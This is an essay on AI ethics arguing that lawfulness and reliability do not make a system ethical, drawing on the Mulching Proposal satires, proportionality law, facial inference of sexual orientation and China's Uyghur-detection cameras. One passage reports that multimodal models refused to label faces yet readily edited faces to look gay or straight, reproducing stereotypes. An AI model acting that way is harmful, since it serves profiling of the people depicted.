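# Whether legal compliance and technical reliability are enough to make AI ethical

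## What it means for an AI system to be lawful and reliable but wrong

An employer can screen job applicants with software that breaks no law and accurately predicts how long each of them would stay, but whether the employer ought to use it is still an open question. Many complaints about artificial intelligence concern plainer faults, such as illegal discrimination, leaks of private data or mistakes, and lawyers and engineers know roughly what to do about those. AI ethics, the field that asks how people ought to build and use such systems, also has to deal with cases where nobody can find such a fault but some people still object. Either they have noticed something that law and engineering miss, or they simply dislike the system.

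### The sufficiency claim

The sufficiency claim is the view that an AI system is ethically acceptable if it complies with the law and works reliably. In its strong form, a critic who accepts that a system is lawful and reliable has no remaining grounds for ethical objection. In its weak form, compliance and reliability only create a presumption that the system is acceptable. To overcome that presumption, a critic has to name a particular wrong and explain why it is still wrong even though the law permits it.

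*Beyond Bias and Compliance* (2023), an essay influenced by Aristotle, charges that companies hold something like the strong form in practice: "The current market frames ethics as a legal issue". This is a critic's impression, unsupported by a survey, so it is weak evidence of how common the view is. The essay's complaint is that compliance establishes what is permissible, but a person can do many permissible things without doing anything good.

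The best argument for deferring to the law is that people disagree about what is right, and a company's ethics team has no special standing to decide for everyone else. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* that democracies have procedures for handling such disagreements. Citizens can write to legislators, comment on draft rules and sit on juries, and officials often have to give reasons for what they decide. On this account, legal rules are "society's best attempt to resolve disagreements". If so, someone who wants to stop a lawful system is asking the rest of society to live by one person's morality.

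Even so, Kolt and colleagues treat the law as a "lower bound" for safe and ethical AI. Their subject is how to design AI systems that follow legal rules, but their reasoning also applies to the people who deploy them. The law doesn't address many important moral questions, covers only a small part of what a community values, and often comes late. They also raise the opposite worry, that strict obedience can be unjust, as the history of civil disobedience suggests. The argument from disagreement is therefore strong where legislators have considered a practice and chosen to allow it. If they have never considered the practice, they have resolved no disagreement about it, and the presumption is much weaker.

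The strong form also has difficulty with changes in the law. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026) note in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* that the European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that infer people's emotions from biometric data at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. Suppose an employer used such a system lawfully on the day before the ban began. On the strong form, the practice was acceptable that day and unacceptable the next, though nothing about the workers or the software had changed. Worse, legislators could not have banned the practice because it was wrong, since on this view it was not wrong until they banned it. Anyone who finds these results odd has already given up the strong form for the weak one.

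### What the conditions cover

Legal compliance means meeting all the law that applies to a system where and when it is used. That includes data protection, discrimination and human rights law as well as any statute about AI, so a system whose owners sincerely call it lawful may still break the law. The place of use can also be hard to determine. Kolt and colleagues list the location of the servers, the developer, the user and the people affected as possible answers.

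Technical reliability means doing accurately, safely and consistently what the system's makers designed it to do, whatever that is. The US standards agency, NIST, uses an industry definition of reliability as the ability "to perform as required, without failure", over a given time and under given conditions. The definition leaves open who does the requiring, and what for. An example makes the gap plain:

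A program that correctly picks out people who live alone is equally accurate whether a charity uses it to send volunteers to visit them or a burglar uses it to choose which houses to rob.

The accuracy score is the same in both cases, so it cannot be what makes one of them acceptable. NIST also recommends basing the decision to deploy a system on a broader assessment of its risks, impacts, costs and benefits, not on reliability alone.

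Safety is the part of reliability that concerns harm. UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), adopted in November 2021, defines safety risks as "unwanted harms". A system that reliably causes harm its operator wants has not malfunctioned, and a safety engineer may have nothing to report because the harm is not "unwanted".

Transparency means disclosing that a system is in use, how it works and why it reached a result. UNESCO values it largely because people who know the reasons for a decision can contest it, and outsiders can detect abuses. More transparency is not always better, because it can conflict with privacy or security. It also doesn't undo the harm when a system wrongs someone, though knowing how it happened helps that person complain.

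Reliability is easy to confuse with what Mukundan and colleagues call validity, which is whether the evidence supports the claim that someone draws from a system's output. In their example, an employer's software accurately forecasts how long employees will remain in a job. The employer reads a low forecast as a sign of poor diligence and rejects the applicant. This involves three steps, which are applying a pattern found among other people to this applicant, attributing a character trait to them, and deciding what to do about it. The accuracy of the forecast does not by itself justify any of these steps, because people also leave jobs over bad conditions or better offers.

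The authors give a short proof that more data of the same kind cannot close the gap. Let *o* stand for everything the employer observes, including who stayed and who left, and let *z* stand for the hidden trait, diligence. Any model of the two together has the form

*p*(*o*, *z*) = *p*(*o*) · *q*(*z* | *o*),

where *p*(*o*) is the pattern in the records and *q*(*z* | *o*) is an assumption about how the trait goes with the records. Add up over all values of *z* and the result is *p*(*o*) again, whichever *q* the employer assumed. A model on which early leavers are lazy and a model on which they had bad managers can thus fit the same records perfectly. Only a different sort of evidence, or an assumption that the employer can defend, will choose between them.

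This matters for the sufficiency claim because many systems that look reliable but wrong have this problem, and it is partly technical. The employer can fix it by measuring diligence some other way, or by making no claims about diligence and using the forecast only as a forecast. Only objections that would still apply after such a fix properly test the sufficiency claim.

### Three objections that can remain

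An expert group appointed by the European Commission made the best-known official statement that such objections exist. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) says trustworthy AI is lawful, ethical, and both technically and socially robust. The AI Standards Hub's short summary of the document, also titled *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), describes each component as "necessary but not sufficient". This contradicts the strong form of the sufficiency claim, but it does so by definition. If ethics is a separate component, then law and robustness cannot already contain it. Someone who doubts that law and robustness leave anything out will want to know what they omit, and there seem to be at least three kinds of answer.

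A purpose objection is that nobody should pursue the goal. It applies, for example, to a man who keeps a careful, legal record of his neighbours' comings and goings to humiliate them in front of the whole street.

Someone who raises a balance objection accepts that the goal is legitimate but thinks other values at stake outweigh it. Suppose a town plans to build a road across its only playground to shorten the drive to work. A shorter drive is worth having, but losing the playground may harm children more than the road helps drivers.

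People who raise a means objection also accept the goal, but they think the way of pursuing it wrongs someone. For example, a manager might hide a recorder in the kitchen to learn what the staff honestly think of the company.

One way to tell the objections apart is to imagine the system working better. If the purpose is bad, better performance makes things worse, because the neighbour with the more complete record can do more damage. A balance objection may weaken or disappear, since the gains grow or the losses shrink. A means objection barely changes, because the manager has still bugged the kitchen even if a clearer recording gives her better information. Objections of this last kind usually rest on a moral constraint, a limit on how one may treat people that holds even when crossing it would bring better results. Perhaps a grave enough emergency could override some constraints, but an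 ordinary gain in accuracy or convenience could not.

### The proportionality test

Courts use a tool that resembles this list, the proportionality test, to decide whether an interference with a right, such as the right to privacy, is justified. The test comes from German administrative law. According to Möller (2012), in *Proportionality*, lawyers generally date its start in constitutional rights law to a German judgment of 1958. Lord Reed (2026), the President of the UK Supreme Court, explains in *What judges talk about when they talk about proportionality* how the test reached Britain. He adopted a four-question version modelled on Canada's in a 2013 case about sanctions on an Iranian bank, and the court has since applied the same questions to other sanctions.

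Suppose a city council wants to catch benefit fraud by reading claimants' electricity data, which would reveal how many people live in a home. A court would go through the following steps.

| Step | Question for the council | Nearest objection |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate aim | Is recovering public money important enough to limit privacy? | Purpose |
| Suitability | Does electricity data help to find fraud at all? | None; this is mostly a technical question |
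| Necessity | Would a less intrusive check work as well? | Means, in part |
| Fair balance | Is the loss of privacy too great for the fraud it would catch? | Balance |

The legal test matches these objections only loosely at every step. Most aims easily pass the test of legitimacy, and Möller explains that judges normally ask whether any legitimate interest could justify the measure, not what the decision-makers really wanted. When the European Court of Human Rights considered Britain's ban on homosexuals in the armed forces, it did not matter legally whether homophobia had motivated the ministers. But a purpose objection is often about the real motive. The man with the notebook could tell a judge that he was protecting the street from burglars. Some aims do fail, and Möller agrees with those who would exclude purely moralistic ones, but he adds that deciding which aims are legitimate "will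 require a moral argument", which the legal test allows for but does not supply.

Suitability is an even lower bar, since a measure passes if it helps slightly. Technical evidence still matters at this step, and accuracy alone may not be enough. Mukundan and colleagues observe that a system can predict outcomes well without any proof that acting on its scores improves them. They would count a benefit in the later weighing only to the extent that the inference behind it is supported. If high electricity use often reflects an ill relative or an old heater, the council should claim a smaller benefit for its scheme.

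The necessity test rules out some bad methods, since an intrusive method fails if a gentler one would work as well. But the test only compares methods, so a method passes once the council has shown that nothing else would work as well. An objection to the method itself can still hold, even when no other method is available.

The fair-balance step is the closest match to a balance objection in ethics. Reed quotes a Canadian chief justice's explanation that the other steps concern the measure's purpose, and only this one takes full account of the harm to people. The step is still narrower than the ethical objection, because it protects legal rights, while the objection can rest on any value, including the good of a landscape or a town's community life. In Britain the test governs public authorities, so the employer with the retention software may never face it. The court also gives the authority's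 own view a degree of respect that depends on the subject, so it can uphold a measure even when the judges would have struck a different balance.

Legal theorists dispute whether weighing can accommodate moral constraints at all. Kumm (2007), in *Political Liberalism and the Structure of Rights*, argued that proportionality is one of three elements in reasoning about rights, alongside reasons that the state may not rely on and prohibitions on using certain means to certain ends. On that view, a measure could pass all four steps of the proportionality test and still violate someone's rights. Kumm had changed his mind by *Human Dignity and Proportionality* (2014), in which he and Walen rejected the idea of a special category of dignity cases outside the test. They argued that constraints arise across a much wider range of cases, and that a judge who balances properly takes them into account.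 On both views, a judge who merely adds up good and bad consequences will miss something. The law itself exempts some rights from balancing, and Reed gives the prohibition of torture as an example of a right in absolute terms.

UNESCO's Recommendation extends proportionality to AI. It provides that none of the processes in a system's life "shall exceed what is necessary to achieve legitimate aims or objectives". Whoever chooses to use AI should be able to show that the method is proportional to a legitimate aim, does not violate human rights, suits the context, and has a rigorous scientific basis. The bar on rights violations is separate from proportionality, so an objection to the means does not depend on weighing them against the aim. UNESCO also rejects social scoring and mass surveillance outright. These principles address companies as well as governments, so they reach further than the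 British test, but they have less force because states apply the Recommendation voluntarily.

### How to judge a case

The first question is whether the system is actually lawful, reliable, safe and transparent, rather than only described that way by its owner. If it fails one of these conditions, its critics and defenders may still agree about whether meeting them all would be enough to make it ethical. The second question is what objection remains when the system meets the conditions, or is imagined to meet them. The third is whether a legal or technical fix would remove that objection.

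A legal repair to an AI system is a rule that lets people go on using it acceptably, such as a right of appeal, a limit on who may see the results or a requirement of consent. A legislature could end almost any dispute by banning the system, but a ban concedes the critic's point. Likewise, a technical repair can answer an objection by making the system accurate enough to justify its role, but removing the function that people objected to concedes the objection.

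Suppose the retention software is lawful, its forecasts are accurate and secure, and applicants know about it. Inferring from a low forecast that someone is lazy is a fault of validity, which the employer can fix by dropping the inference. Applicants may also complain that they cannot respond to the forecast, and a right to human review would meet much of that complaint. But a person still loses a job because of what other people did. Mukundan and colleagues think that dignity requires taking the person seriously as an individual, although they accept that evidence about a population can legitimately inform a forecast about one of its members. The employer can reply that every recruiter relies on such patterns, usually with less care, and that filling a vacancy badly burdens colleagues too. On those facts, the remaining objection looks like a question of how to balance these interests. It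 would be much weaker if a rejected applicant could easily find similar work elsewhere, and stronger if every large employer in the region used the same forecast.

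## The Mulching Proposal: a fair and transparent system for killing the elderly

Keyes, Hutson and Durbin (2019) wrote *A Mulching Proposal* for a conference on human-computer interaction, as a satire in the deadpan style of an ordinary case study. It describes a system that kills old people and turns them into food. Reasonable people are less likely to disagree about this system than about software that forecasts how long a job applicant will stay. The paper satirises a set of standards that researchers summarise as fairness, accountability and transparency, or FAT. A fair system lacks biases that lead to discriminatory outcomes, and an accountable one answers to the people subject to it. *A Mulching Proposal* tries to make the murderous system meet all three standards.

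### The company and its system

Logan-Nolan Industries, an invented multinational, sees a business opportunity in ageing Western populations and the likely loss of farmland to climate change. It pays the families of elderly volunteers, grinds the volunteers into a nutrient slurry and sells the result as imitation hash browns, bananas and butter. Early trials make money, but volunteers run short, so the company stops asking for them and automates recruitment.

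An algorithm searches social media and communications data for people with few social ties. A computer vision program then uses photographs of everyone below a set level of connectedness to identify those who seem to be over 60. The company sends their details to patrolling drones, which seize these people on sight and carry them to the nearest processing centre. Focus groups react badly to the plan, so the company invites the researchers in to calm people down.

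### The audit and the repairs

The researchers first check whether the system's mistakes fall evenly across racial and gender groups. They test it on 900 photographs of employees and relatives, treating their employment contracts as consent. The system selects 44.6% of cisgender white men, 33.3% of cisgender white women, and under 4% of every trans and non-binary group. The engineers then add data on 3,000 more people, particularly women, trans people and people of colour. Afterwards, the selection rates for all thirty groups lie between 41.2% and 56.9%.

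The new rates are much more equal, but only because they rose for every group except white men, whose rate stayed at 44.6%, which the paper doesn't point out. The simple average of the thirty rates rose from 9% to about 50%. If a measure of fairness only compares groups with each other, a company can satisfy it by killing more people as easily as by killing fewer. The audit also has a technical flaw, because it measures how often the system selects people from each group, not how often it selects them by mistake. A competent auditor would fix that, but the fix would not help the victims.

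At first, nobody can complain about a wrong selection, so the proposal adds an accountability procedure. The drone tells people that the system has selected them and gives them ten seconds to say whether this is an error. Those who object speak to a human operator, who discusses their age and usefulness to society and can reverse the decision. After a death, the company sends the family the serial numbers of any food products containing their relative, and the family has 30 days to appeal. The company cannot bring the relative back, but it offers another elderly person of equal or greater quality at a discount.

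The first of these appeals could save some lives, but it only lets people argue that the system has misclassified them. Someone who really is over 60 and friendless cannot appeal on the grounds that they do not want to die.

For transparency, the drone lists the variables behind the decision, such as the number of Facebook friends and birthday cards, with the person's score on each. People who narrowly escape receive the same details by letter. The company puts up warning signs, promises not to sue researchers who examine its software, and opens a website where the public can upload photographs to see the model's assessment of them. The executives are pleased because the letters are free advertising and the website collects more data.

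Each repair roughly meets the requirement in its heading, but the system still kills people for being old and lonely. If the company's goal is to produce food, the objection is to its means, since feeding people is good. If it wants fewer old people, the objection is to the purpose itself. Making the classifier more accurate would not address either objection.

### The argument as a reductio

A reductio refutes an assumption by deriving an absurd conclusion from it. Set out in steps, the satire's argument is:

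1. Suppose that any fair, accountable and transparent system is ethically acceptable.
2. The repaired mulching system is fair, accountable and transparent.
3. Therefore the repaired mulching system is ethically acceptable.
4. But it is not acceptable, because it kills people against their will to make food.
5. Therefore the supposition in line 1 is false.

The argument is valid, and hardly anyone would deny line 4. Line 2 is easier to attack. A ten-second appeal is a sham, and selecting people by age is discrimination even if it falls equally on every race. But the company could fix these faults. Suppose it draws names by lottery from the whole adult population, publishes its code, and gives everyone selected a year to appeal, a free lawyer and an independent tribunal to check that the draw was not rigged. They would get a better procedure than most people get when a bank refuses them a loan,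 but killing them would still be mass murder.

A defender of line 1 could instead say that killing people for food is never fair to them, whatever the procedure. This is true in the ordinary sense of "fair", and it makes line 1 more plausible. But then nobody can establish that a system is fair by comparing rates between groups. An auditor would first have to decide whether the system wrongs people, which the audit was supposed to find out.

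### Two replies

One reply is that nobody believes line 1, which is largely true of what scholars have written. LPE Project's *The Second Wave of Algorithmic Accountability* distinguishes a first wave of research on improving existing systems from a second wave on whether anyone should use them at all. It quotes Julia Powles and Helen Nissenbaum, who ask, "Which systems really deserve to be built?"

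Still, people can reject a claim and go on working as if it were true. *Four Years of FAccT* (2022), a review of papers from the field's main conference, found that most articles on fairness concerned unequal outcomes between social groups. Work on accountability mostly proposed auditing tools or industry standards. This is weak evidence about what the researchers believed, since people can study one part of a subject without thinking it is the whole. The design of the tools is better evidence. *To Build or Not to Build?* (Chappidi and Singh, 2026) cites an earlier finding that most existing toolkits assume somebody has already decided to develop the system. An organisation that relies on such a toolkit may never ask whether to build, even if the toolkit's designers think it should.

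The other, stronger reply is that killing people is illegal. The sufficiency claim requires compliance with all applicable law, and Logan-Nolan uses its drones to commit kidnapping and murder. Even someone who holds the strong form of the claim can therefore condemn the company without appealing to ethics. The satire tests procedural and technical criteria, but not legal compliance.

The story can be extended so that it does, by supposing that a legislature legalises the mulching of people over 60. Defenders of the strong form might answer that constitutions and human rights treaties would forbid such a law, but we can suppose that those are repealed too. They would then have to call mulching acceptable or retreat to the weak form, on which lawfulness creates only a presumption. The extended story is therefore a serious problem for the strong form but not for the weak form, because mulching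 is wrong enough to overcome any presumption.

Neither reply refutes a narrower conclusion, that passing such an audit is no evidence that a system should exist. A harmless service with the same procedures would get the same audit results as the mulching system. Something other than the audit has to rule out the mulching system, and the law does. But the law is less help where it is silent or permissive, as it may be about software that guesses people's sexual orientation from their faces. The satire cannot show that any such system is wrong, because it relies on readers already accepting line 4, which is usually what people disagree about in real disputes.

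### Slurry-as-a-Service

Seven years later, Keyes and Hutson returned to the joke with new co-authors in *Slurry-as-a-Service* (Hong, Eiger and colleagues, 2026). This time the target is pluralistic alignment, research on making AI language models reflect the values of many different people. In *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models*, Sorensen (2025) explains that such research is needed because most earlier work on alignment had assumed, for simplicity, that preferences are "monolithic".

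The imaginary product, ValueMulch, lets each community configure its own mulching. Customers can choose a template such as "Dignity-First Mulching" or upload a moral framework of their own, including a sacred text. On one plan, the system infers a community's values from surveillance and purchase history, which saves people the trouble of stating them. The language model then receives a description of the community *C*, the attributes of its members and a number *T*. It returns a set of people to mulch, *X*, with a written justification, where

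*X* ⊂ *C* and |*X*| = *T*.

The second condition requires the model to select exactly *T* people, so somebody has set the number of deaths before anyone's values enter the model. One satisfied resident remarks, "At least we get a say in how the AI decides to kill." The community can influence who dies, but only the person who sets *T* can prevent all the deaths, by setting it to zero.

Hong and colleagues report a test with 10,378 entries from 32 communities. For each group in a community, they measure

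error = |actual mulching rate − rate the community prefers|.

Across three communities, the errors range from 0.00 to 0.04 for groups that include women, immigrants, disabled people and dissidents. An error of 0.00 for dissidents means that the system kills them at the rate their neighbours want. The researchers discard complaints as outliers and replace them with computer-generated survey answers. They also test the model on a safety benchmark, which checks, among other things, that the model cites the right section of the community's constitution while mulching. They admit that the benchmark "does not measure moral correctness".

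The two satires use different standards of success. The 2019 researchers wanted similar rates for every group. The 2026 satire is aimed at the assumption that a system is acceptable if it accurately represents the values of the people it serves. Under its measure, a system that spreads the deaths evenly does badly if the community wants to mulch only immigrants. The example works because a system that accurately models a community's prejudice will also act on it.

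Researchers in the field could reply that they want to accommodate disagreement about matters like religion or manners, within limits that protect everybody. This is a good reply, but they cannot get those limits from the preference data the limits are meant to restrain. Hong and colleagues say in a footnote that they do not think all alignment work is evil. They claim only that treating values as a technical problem may not be enough, and the example supports that claim.

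### Declining to build

Neither satire covers what engineers should do if an employer asks them to help with a system they think is wrong. The field's main conference, then called FAT*, held a 90-minute plenary session on this question in January 2020. In the abstract for the session, *When Not to Design, Build, or Deploy*, Barocas, Biega and colleagues (2020) observe that most of the field's work had focused on changing models and systems. They ask which values should guide a decision not to build, and how engineers could defend that decision to their superiors. The session's web page, ACM FAT*'s *When Not to Design, Build, or Deploy* (2020), lists speakers from Facebook, Google and OpenAI, so the topic interested people inside the industry as well as its critics.

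In the set of slides from Barocas and colleagues, one speaker's slide on using facial and emotion recognition to monitor schoolchildren was headed "When Not to Deploy (Yet)". The "Yet" matters because engineers can answer the objection of people who would accept the software if it were more accurate, but not the objection of people who think no school should watch children in this way.

*When the Implication Is Not to Design (Technology)*, an earlier paper by Baumer and Silberman (2011), offers a more definite method. It proposes asking whether a low-tech approach would work equally well, whether the technology would do more harm than the situation it addresses, and whether it solves a version of the problem that a computer can handle instead of the real one. Baumer and Silberman doubted, for instance, that gardeners need temperature sensors to decide where to plant tomatoes when they could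 ask their neighbours. The question about harm would stop the mulching system. The question about low-tech alternatives could rule out the drones, since a person with a van could replace them, but not the killing. These questions mainly test whether a computer is the right tool, so a bad goal can pass some of them.

Even engineers with a good reason to refuse may lack the power to do so. Barocas and colleagues note that the final decision usually rests with someone more senior. In a survey of software practitioners, *Who Speaks for Ethics?* (2025), 68 of 181 respondents said they had been asked to contribute to software they considered unethical. Many of their concerns were about privacy and data security, so better law or engineering might have addressed a good number of them. Barabas (2022), in *Refusal in Data Ethics*, adds that an hourly data-entry worker has much more to lose by walking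 away than a Google engineer does.

Organisations do abandon AI systems, but often for reasons other than ethics. Chappidi and Singh examined 91 publicly reported cases and found ethical concerns in 81, as one would expect of cases taken from a database of AI controversies. They also surveyed practitioners about projects that their organisations had dropped or that the respondents thought should have been dropped. Ethical concerns played a part in only 3 of these 17 projects, and development difficulties in 14. The sample is tiny, but if the pattern is general, organisations are least likely to drop harmful systems that work well and cost little.

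Outsiders may then have to stop it. In *The Fall of an Algorithm*, Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues (2024) studied 40 campaigns against algorithms, 24 of which had led to the algorithm being abandoned. They chose cases partly for variety and good documentation, so these figures don't show how often such campaigns succeed. In Arkansas, an algorithm cut home care hours for people on Medicaid, the public health insurance programme, and one recipient asked the state to go back to human assessors. The state abandoned the algorithm three years later, after a court had invalidated it. Here the law provided a remedy, but it came late for people who had lost care.

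The best argument against refusing is that someone less scrupulous will do the work. Prospect's *Want to stop harmful tech?* (2023) discusses this argument in connection with the American Institute of Architects, which in 2020 banned its members from designing spaces for execution or prolonged solitary confinement. If the prisons will be built anyway, perhaps humane architects should design them. Likewise, if nobody can stop Logan-Nolan, a researcher who persuades it to replace the ten-second appeal with a year-long one may save many lives. She can believe the change is worth making and still find the system unacceptable, but the satire tends to treat these two judgements as one.

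Much depends on whether the repair reduces the harm and whether the researcher's help makes the company look respectable. The fairness repair does not reduce the harm, since it multiplies the deaths. Barabas also warns against optimising harmful systems, but researchers who refuse to do so can still act in other ways. According to Prospect, her team had hoped to improve the algorithms that recommend whether to release defendants before trial, until community organisers persuaded her that this risked perpetuating a greater injustice. The team instead built a model that estimated the risk that a judge would unlawfully deprive someone of liberty.

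## Inferring sexual orientation and ethnicity from faces

Researchers have trained software to guess from a photograph whether someone is gay. Chinese companies have advertised cameras that detect whether a passer-by looks Uyghur (the Uyghurs are a mostly Muslim people from north-west China). Unlike the mulching system, both technologies are real, and neither requires a change in the law. An ethics board approved the research on sexual orientation, and Chinese police ordered the software for detecting Uyghurs.

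### The 2018 study

Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski published *Deep neural networks are more accurate than humans* in a leading psychology journal in 2018. They used 35,326 pictures from public profiles on a US dating website and included only white adults who had described themselves as gay or straight.

They used VGG-Face, an existing neural network that recognises the same person in different pictures by turning each face into 4,096 numbers. They compressed these to 500 numbers and fitted a simple statistical formula that converts these 500 numbers into a probability that the person is gay. They tested the formula on people whose pictures they had left out when fitting it.

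Their measure of accuracy, the AUC, is the chance that the software gives a higher score to a randomly chosen gay person than to a randomly chosen straight one. Random guessing would score 0.50. With one photograph of each person, the software scored 0.81 for men and 0.71 for women, and with five it scored 0.91 and 0.83. Human judges who saw one photograph scored 0.61 for men and 0.54 for women.

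Kosinski and Wang point out in their *Author Note*, a reply to critics, that Stanford University's review board approved the research. The board approved a study of photographs and did not decide whether a police force or an employer may use the method.

### From pairs to populations

A score of 0.91 means that the software picked out the gay man in 91% of pairs made up of one gay man and one straight man. It does not mean that the software is right about 91 men in every 100. Half the men in the test were gay, while Kosinski and Wang put the share in the population at about 7%.

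They give an example of 1,000 men, 70 of them gay, and software with an AUC of 0.91. If somebody flags the 100 men with the highest scores, 47 of them are gay and 53 are straight, so the flag is wrong more often than right.

The reason is that there are so many more straight men to make mistakes about. The software has flagged 47 of the 70 gay men, or 67%, and only 53 of the 930 straight men, or 5.7%. If *g* is the share of gay men in the group, the share of flagged men who are gay is

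0.67*g* / (0.67*g* + 0.057(1 − *g*)).

With the same software and cut-off, this is 92% in a group that is half gay and 47% in a group that is 7% gay.

Some critics conclude that such a classifier has little use on the general population. Kosinski and Wang reply that 100 men picked at random would include only seven gay men, so the software does nearly seven times better than chance. Nine of the ten men with the highest scores are gay. The software is too unreliable for someone who needs to be sure about a particular man, but a persecutor willing to ruin the lives of 53 straight men might find it very useful.

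### A warning about an existing danger

Kosinski and Wang insist that they "did not build a privacy-invading tool". Companies and governments already had face-recognition software and billions of photographs, and some companies had patented methods for inferring personal traits from faces. They argue that publishing the study taught potential abusers very little but alerted gay people and legislators to a risk they hadn't known about. They cite as a precedent Kosinski's 2013 finding that Facebook "Likes" reveal intimate traits. Within weeks, Facebook stopped making Likes public by default.

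The psychologist Alexander Todorov disagreed. According to *A Replication Study* (Leuner, 2019), he thought merely discussing the possibility might encourage repressive governments to try it. This is a real risk even if the method is standard, because a ministry may not fund a project until somebody shows that it can work.

The paper also made a claim about the causes of sexual orientation that it did not need in order to warn gay people of the danger to their privacy. *The reanimation of pseudoscience in machine learning and its ethical repercussions* (Andrews, Smart and Birhane, 2024) quotes the paper's preprint, which claimed "strong support" for the theory that hormones before birth influence both the shape of the face and sexual orientation. The *Author Note* now says that the study was not designed to explore that theory.

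Still, the defence reasonably justifies publishing the study, but not using such software on strangers, because it rests on the premise that such use would be dangerous.

### What the software detects

The main technical criticism is that the software may have learned how gay and straight people present themselves rather than the shape of their faces. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues made this case in *Do algorithms reveal sexual orientation or just expose our stereotypes?* They noticed that the average straight woman in the study's composite pictures seemed to wear eyeshadow. Glasses and facial hair also differed, and the angle of a self-portrait can make a chin look larger or a nose shorter. In their own survey, eight yes-or-no questions about grooming and lifestyle distinguished lesbian from straight women with an AUC of 0.70, almost the same as the software's score from one photograph.

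Kosinski and Wang answered that the outline of the face alone was somewhat predictive, and that outlines are hard to change. Two researchers later repeated the experiment with new photographs from dating sites.

| Study | Photographs per person | AUC, men | AUC, women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 2018 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| | 5 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| South African replication, 2019 | 1 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
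| | 3 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| US replication, 2022 | Average over all available | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| | 5 | 0.80 | 0.73 |

In the South African study, Leuner used 20,910 photographs of people from many countries. He found only weak links between orientation and the angle of the head. The software worked about as well on men after he balanced the groups for glasses or facial hair, so those cues can't be the whole explanation. But he then shrank the pictures to a blur of 25 coloured squares and trained a model on them. It scored 0.63 for men and 0.72 for women, about as well as his model based on facial shape. The outline of the face, which had been important evidence for a biological explanation, was among the weakest predictors in his data.

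The US study, Dawei Wang's (2022) *Where Do We Come From?*, covered the middle of each picture. The software did better than chance even when only a thin border, 3.3% of the image, was showing. Gay men's photographs were also brighter than straight men's, in the background as well as the face. The author suggests that people choose different pictures or settings, perhaps without meaning to. Kosinski and Wang cite both studies as successful replications. The prediction did replicate, but the new evidence weakens the claim that the software reads fixed features of the face.

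The statistician Andrew Gelman published a more serious allegation about the original data on his blog, in *Gayface Data Replicability Problems*, on behalf of an anonymous psychologist. When the psychologist's collaborator reshuffled the shared data and selected the sample again, every AUC fell below 0.57. Gelman had not checked the analysis, and Wang and Kosinski had altered the shared files to protect people's anonymity, so the allegation is unproven. Both replications used other photographs and scored well above 0.57, so the general finding doesn't depend on the disputed data.

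A more recent paper, *Physiognomy Revisited* (Datta, Dutta and KhudaBukhsh, 2026), tested Google and OpenAI models that handle both text and images, using computer-generated faces. When shown a single face, the models consistently refused to say whether the person was gay. Yet Google's carried out almost every request to make a face look gay or straight, and OpenAI's carried out most. A separate classifier could tell the "gay" edits from the "straight" ones 83% to 88% of the time. Because the faces didn't belong to real people, this is evidence of consistent stereotypes in the models rather than a replication of the 2018 result.

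For privacy, it matters less whether the clue is a jawline or a sunny background, because people can't easily remove a clue they don't know about. But if the clues lie mostly in how people choose their photographs, the software may do worse on passport pictures or street camera footage.

### Uyghur alarms in China

Chinese authorities have detained Uyghurs in large numbers since 2016, in what the government calls a re-education campaign. In December 2020 IPVM, a US firm that researches surveillance equipment, reported in *Huawei / Megvii Uyghur Alarms* that the technology company Huawei had tested face-recognition software made by another Chinese firm, Megvii, in 2018. The confidential test report listed a "Uyghur alert" among the software's basic functions and recorded that the alert had passed.

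Huawei replied that this was only a test, that nobody had used the system in the real world, and that the company obeyed the law wherever it operated. Megvii said it did not design its products to target or label ethnic groups. China's foreign ministry called the report slander. That same month, Alibaba said it was "dismayed to learn" that its cloud division had developed a similar feature, as Hong Kong Free Press reported in *Alibaba dismayed that Alibaba Cloud developed feature* (2020). Alibaba said it had only tested the feature and had since removed ethnic labels from its products.

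The record of Hikvision, a large camera maker, is harder to reconcile with its statements. On one product page, it offered to distinguish Uyghurs from Han Chinese, the country's majority, with at least 90% accuracy. IPVM's *Hikvision Admits Minority Recognition, Now Claims Canceled* quotes the company as saying it had removed a recognition function that "was not focused on any single ethnic group". But in December 2022 a county in southern China awarded a $6 million contract that specified Hikvision equipment with Uyghur detection, according to The China Project's *Hikvision still sells Uyghur-tracking surveillance cameras, and they use NVIDIA chips* (2023). In a letter to its partners headed *IMPORTANT* (November 2023), Hikvision again denied offering such recognition. These documents are good evidence of what officials ordered and companies advertised up to 2023, but weaker evidence of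 how many cameras ran the software or how well it worked.

Some government standards and contracts in China called for software that detects ethnicity. Healy (2021) told the Uyghur Tribunal, an unofficial inquiry in London, about a draft police standard from 2017 that called for software to sort faces into "Uyghur/Non-Uyghur". The police ministry never published that draft, but a similar national standard from the same year asked for systems that detect ethnicity and skin colour. Surveillance companies helped to write such standards, according to Asher-Schapiro's *China found using surveillance firms to help write ethnic-tracking specs*. IPVM found 12 government projects that required Uyghur detection. A company that won one of those contracts would have had to supply Uyghur detection to comply with it.

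IPVM's report on the Huawei test describes the software as legal in China. A lawyer could dispute that, since China's constitution prohibits discrimination against any ethnic group. But a Uyghur who objects to the cameras would have to persuade the same state that ordered them. The Cyberspace Administration of China has since issued privacy rules, the *Measures for the Security Management of Facial Recognition Technology Applications*. These require, for instance, that apps offer another way to log in and that face data stay on the device that collected it, which wouldn't prevent a camera from sorting people by ethnicity.

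Academic journals can also act as a check. Datta and colleagues note that criticism of research on inferring traits from faces has led to retractions. But retracting a paper because its subjects never consented or its data were poor leaves open whether a journal should publish a sound study, with willing volunteers, on how to recognise Uyghurs.

### When better accuracy makes things worse

A better classifier would answer some of the objections. In the example of 1,000 men, a perfect one would not flag the 53 straight men. Tests on people of every race could answer the complaint that the original study included only white people. Andrews and colleagues trace the harm of such systems to bad science: "Wrong theories generate wrong interventions. Wrong interventions cause harm." Bad science explains the harm to the straight men, but the software correctly identified the other 47 as gay, and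 they may be in greater danger.

Researchers used people's dating photographs without asking. Leuner told The Register (2019) that getting permission was "not feasible for a study like this". The objection to using the photographs this way is about how the research was done, so greater accuracy would not answer it, and it would apply equally to a study that found nothing.

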